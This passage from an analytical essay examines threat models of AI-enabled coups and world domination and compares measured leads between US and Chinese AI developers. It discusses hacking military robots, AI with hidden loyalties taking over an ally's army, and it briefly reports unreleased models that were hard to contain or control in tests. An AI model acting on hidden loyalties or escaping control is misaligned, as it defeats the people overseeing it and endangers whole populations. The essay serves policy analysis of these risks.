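The group could use this lead to hack the country's own military robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hackers could take control of an automated force as well as disable it. If one company's AI had designed most of the robots, many might have the same flaws. The hackers could take over some and switch off others, whereas an attack on a foreign rival would have to get past defences that the rival had built with its own AI.

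Alternatively, the group could design new weapons and build them secretly in automated factories. That would take longer and depend much more on what superintelligence could do with a small amount of industry. Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government. He thought the most obvious use of that access would be to work out how to get such AI deployed.

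In 2026, the AI company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that with such a model, fewer people are needed to cause serious disruption at a critical moment. It praises Anthropic's approach but objects that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves.

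The case shows that one company can have a dangerous ability before most of its country does. It is weaker evidence about coups. No country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with robots, so a hacker could disrupt an army but not take over a whole one. The writer also expected competitors to catch up soon.

### What could stop a coup

Rival companies are an obstacle. If a second company's AI ran half of the armed forces, the first company couldn't count on that half not to intervene. A rival could also sell its best model to the legislature, which would then be only as far behind the first company as the rival was. *AI-enabled coups* reports that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. But it says the number of leading projects will probably fall as costs rise, progress accelerates, and governments perhaps merge projects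 for security.

They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and require several people to approve orders to large groups of robots. They also want companies to share their strongest general-purpose AI with auditors, employees, legislators from different parties and trusted foreign governments, which would make it harder for anyone to gain exclusive access. Sharing would help less against a president whose robots were already loyal, because opponents would need force as well as good advice.

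AI that refused unlawful orders would address that problem more directly, since it would replace the soldiers who might have refused. But plotters could use their own AI to search for a legal loophole that human soldiers would have dismissed. Having robots defer to a committee of judges would let the committee stage a coup, and robots that decided for themselves when to defend the constitution could be dangerous if they decided wrongly. Davidson and his coauthors don't claim to have solved this, and recommend testing the rules on an enormous number of unusual cases.

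A dispute in 2026 showed how a government might respond to such limits. Firstpost reports that Anthropic refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the US Department of War then designated the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute wasn't about a coup, but it suggests that having several suppliers can weaken a safeguard even as it makes it harder for one company to seize power, because a government can look for a supplier that imposes fewer limits.

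Foreign states might intervene as well. The coup by 150 soldiers in Gabon lasted only a couple of days before French troops restored the president. Foreign troops could not do the same in the United States or China, because nuclear weapons would protect whoever had seized power there. Foreign governments could still shelter opponents, supply them with AI or refuse to trade with the new regime.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that people have permanently lost control, and that one must also explain why the usual ways of correcting such concentration fail. Davidson and his coauthors explain well why strikes and disobedience by soldiers might no longer limit those in power. Their case is much weaker where several companies have similar AI and the armed forces still consist mostly of people.

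### From one country to the world

*AI-enabled coups* also suggests that whoever seized power in the country that leads in AI could effectively rule the world if that country gained extreme dominance over all others.

A coup could help the country keep its lead by making it easier to ban AI sales abroad. Forethought points out that many Americans would object to making themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance, but a ruler whose AI ran the government and much of the economy could ignore them. The ruler could also combine the computers of every AI company in the country, as the government does in one ending of *AI 2027*.

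But a coup could also drive away the country's allies. If Europe and Japan refused to cooperate with an American dictator, the US-led bloc would lose its narrow majority of world output.

The coup would also take time. If the country were six months ahead and the coup took four, its ruler would have only two months of that lead left, unless the combined computers extended it. Rivals would become more alarmed too. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter reasoned that people willing to seize power at home would probably be willing to end the international race by force. Foreign governments could draw the same conclusion and begin sabotage or build up their defences.

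The methods that work at home also don't give the ruler control of a foreign great power. Chinese soldiers and robots wouldn't take orders from an American dictator, and China would still have its own AI and nuclear weapons. Davidson thinks the leaders of China and Russia could use AI to complete their control at home fairly easily, because they already have so much of it. Their existing control hasn't let either of them rule the other great powers.

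The exception would be countries that ran their armed forces on American AI, because an American ruler might be able to use hidden loyalties in that AI to take over an ally's army in much the same way as the American army.

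## How far apart AI developers are now

People who discuss what a lead in AI would be worth usually assume its length, often six months. Several organisations now try to measure developers' actual leads. Their estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from a couple of weeks to seven months, partly because the organisations measure different things and partly because outsiders can't test the strongest models.

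### The latest measurements

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it reports for 264 models. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

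Other measures make China look closer. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. The comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one (Fortune, 2026). A summary on daily.dev gives the percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a separate estimate by Bloomberg's research arm.

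| Comparison | Measure and period | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Top US model and Google's best | ECI, October 2026 | 3 points |
| US and China | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| US and China | ECI, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, mid-2026 | 5 points |
| US and China | Stanford, Arena scores, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| US and China | Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | 6% |
| Closed and open-weight | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
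| Closed and open-weight | Stanford, 2026 report | 3.3% |
| Closed and open-weight | Cybersecurity version of the ECI, October 2026 | 6–7 months, 11 points |

The leading American companies are very close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the average pace. Google had seemed much further behind in early September, when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, so the nine-point jump partly reflects which model Google chose to release.

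China's lag has averaged seven months, but Epoch AI found that it had ranged from four to 14. Epoch also found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, though its figures end in December 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, reports that Kimi K3 scored 158, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That five-point gap is equivalent to a lag of a little over four months.

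Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3 behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. A chart by Artificial Analysis that plots scores against cost also shows that no cheaper model scores as high as Kimi K3. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

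Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that these models were four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the one between countries. The two still differ because some Chinese companies offer their best models only through their own services.

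### Why the measurements disagree

The percentages from Arena are hard to interpret. Arena rates models much as chess players are rated, so only the difference between two scores matters. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though no model had changed. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points, enough for people to prefer its answer at least 85% of the time. China has clearly caught up a lot on this measure. But people vote for the answer they like, which is a poor guide to how well a model could break into a military network.

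Tests that have become too easy also make the gap look smaller. Daily.dev's summary of the Stanford report puts models near 100% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. Two models that both score near 100% will look equal even if one is much better at harder work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models of different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits models of its own period. They think recent open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do real coding work, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work despite the excitement about it in January 2025.

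The order of the models also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 167. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible part of websites. Moonshot published its own results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A company can choose which results to publish, so even these figures may make Kimi K3 look better than it is.

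A trailing developer's lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until the developer releases a better model. Mantell and Stewart place GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, level with closed models from six or seven months before October. But GLM-5.3 was already out in August, so it was probably about five months behind when it was released.

Epoch's figures of four months and 8 points also look inconsistent, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the average pace. One reason is that scores rise in jumps. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, Kimi K2.6, released in April, had 151.6. Closed models had passed that level five months earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro jumped to 153.5, and GPT-5.5 reached 158.2 the same week Kimi K2.6 came out.

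Small differences in these scores mean little. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5. Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds results. Astra's score, for example, rose from 166 to 169. Anyone comparing one model's old score with another's new score could mistake such a change for a real gap.

Benchmarks may also make followers in general look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. None of the models could reliably meet its standards. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

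### Models that outsiders can't test

Public comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, comparing released models understates how far ahead these companies are of anyone without similar unreleased models.

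An online comment that begins *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* shows how much unreleased models can change the estimated gap. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. On that evidence, China was less than two months behind. But Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February. Including Mythos, the comment put the true gap at about six months.

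That estimate assumes Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Chinese companies could also have unreleased models, and the Axios report gave insiders' opinions rather than scores. Still, American companies seem to be holding more back. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns.

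Unreleased models matter a great deal in a contest between a controller and its rivals, because a controller can use a model without selling it. However, the November report also described the internal models as hard to contain or control in tests. Such a model adds fully to a company's lead only if the company can get it to follow instructions.

### What helps followers catch up

Training a model on a better model's answers is called *distillation*, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. But Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of using false accounts to get around its restrictions on who can use Claude.

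SCSP has collected the accusations, which cover at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of them to people linked to Alibaba, who allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be easy for an ordinary customer, so individual accounts might not have stood out. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

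It is much less clear how far distillation has closed the gap. SCSP estimates from Epoch's chart that the Chinese lag fell from 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from copying.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. They are interested in what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the distinction also matters for a controller that wants to dominate its rivals. It would presumably stop selling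 access to its best model, and followers can't distil a model they can't query. The lag measured today, while American companies sell to almost everyone, could therefore be shorter than the lag such a controller would have.

Stealing the model itself would close the gap faster. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out the five-point scale on which observers usually give AI companies two or three:

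- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

A company at level 3 therefore can't expect to keep its model from a great power determined to steal it. In October 2026 Parrack cited the RAND report and still judged that the leading companies were not on course to withstand a state, and would probably need help. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay suggests Anthropic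 takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the company's defences would now stop a state.

Unlike distillation, theft could give a rival a model that the leader has never released. But the thief would fall behind again once the leader trained a better one.

Followers can also read what the leaders publish. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that AI companies have published many of their central ideas, including the basic design of language models and the use of human feedback to train them. After a Meta model called LLaMA leaked in March 2023, programmers outside the company produced improved versions within weeks. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose physics has been in textbooks for generations. Only nine countries have built a bomb because enriched uranium is so hard to get, whereas AI chips are sold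 around the world and export controls on them have been leaky.

### What lets leaders pull away

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack guesses that the American company's research is about 1.9 times as fast. If the two companies started level and neither learned from the other, after a year the American one would have done research that would take its competitor 1.9 years, so it would be about eleven months ahead.

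Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Parrack adds that if China used half of its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount of computing power for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else.

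Export controls are meant to preserve this advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies also use American chips. The paper reports that US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia, which the controls don't prevent. In December 2025 the White House also allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Dotterrer notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters then mainly used chips of the same generation.

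AI itself now speeds up research, which could become the most important of these forces. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

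Progress had already sped up before this. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about progress in diplomacy or military planning. It also covers only one company, so it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is moving than its rivals. Suppose a Chinese competitor is seven months behind. If Anthropic moves twice as fast for six months while the competitor keeps its old pace, the competitor will then need 13 months to reach the point Anthropic has reached. If the competitor also doubles its speed, for example by using American models in its own research, it will need only three and a half months to cover the original seven-month gap.

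### The lead that Anthropic wants

Anthropic's 2028 paper argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic has an interest in this policy, which would hold back its competitors. The figure is also a forecast of the policy's effect, and the paper doesn't derive it from a model or from data on past controls.

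The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, yet the gap in ECI scores between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic says Chinese companies kept up by evading the controls and copying American models. That may be right, and China might have caught up completely without the controls, but nobody has yet seen how far ahead American companies would get if the controls worked as intended.

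The paper predicts that such a lead would deter aggression and give the United States bargaining power, but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a race must have a finish line and that a decisive strategic advantage would be one. Anthropic wants a much longer lead than the present one, but does not claim that it would settle the contest permanently.

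Anthropic also claims a government could put some new abilities, such as finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones, into use "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, but a government would also need the drones. Dotterrer, who has worked on AI for the US Army, describes military adoption as much slower. Models have to run on ships and aircraft without a reliable connection to a data centre, and the Army struggles to keep the specialists who can adapt them. The Department of Defense has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which suggests officials think the usual pace is too slow.

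### What a seven-month lag is worth

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI software becomes about six times as efficient each year, meaning that developers can reach the same performance with a sixth of the computing power. If both sides follow that path, a seven-month lag is worth

6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8.

The leader could get about 2.8 times as much work out of each chip. Dotterrer gives a slower rate, with efficiency tripling each year, which would reduce the advantage from the same lag to 1.9 times. At either rate, America's larger number of chips matters more than the lag. With nine times as many chips and 2.8 times the efficiency, the United States could run about 25 times as much AI work of a given quality.

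The efficiency ratio would become very large only if progress were much faster or the lag much longer. The table's right-hand column shows efficiency growing twice as fast, at sixfold every six months. METR measured performance on tasks, not efficiency, so the column only illustrates what such an acceleration could do.

| Time lag | Sixfold a year | Sixfold every six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
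| 7 months | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 12 months | 6 | 36 |
| 24 months | 36 | about 1,300 |

Efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. For a leader to be 64 times as efficient as a rival seven months behind, efficiency would have to double about every five weeks. At the present rate, the rival would have to be about 28 months behind. The lead that Anthropic hopes for would make the leader 6 to 36 times as efficient, or 36 to 1,300 times if progress also doubled in speed. A leader that sped up and kept its advances to itself could therefore move a long way down the table within a few years.

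A modest ratio can still make a big difference on a particular task. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all in *Slay the Spire*, a video game that requires long-term planning, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A follower six months behind would have lost most of the games that the leader won. At the hardest difficulty, the best models still won only about a fifth of their games, so a six-month lead would help much less.

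### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, leaving nearly everyone else with weaker models. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of a lead in a dangerous ability, in this case hacking.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 162. By October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 171, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI overtook Mythos Preview within about six months. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, was still behind Mythos Preview at 160. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

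Defenders used the time to repair their software. Anthropic reports that in April, with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic sells the model, and its figure counts bugs of any severity. But the figure suggests that even a well-maintained program had many undiscovered flaws that better AI could help find within a month.

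A hostile controller could have used the same month to collect those flaws and keep them secret. Anthropic similarly argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The release doesn't show how much damage an attacker could have done, because Anthropic gave the model to defenders and finding a flaw in a browser is only the first step towards disabling a country's power grid or armed forces.

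The controller would also have had to choose between attack and defence. People in China also use Firefox, so each repair that protects Americans also closes a way into Chinese computers. If the controller kept the flaws secret, it could use them to attack, but its own citizens would remain exposed to them. Judging by the Mythos release, a competing company might have been able to find many of the flaws almost at once, and anyone with a good open-weight model might have been able to within a year.
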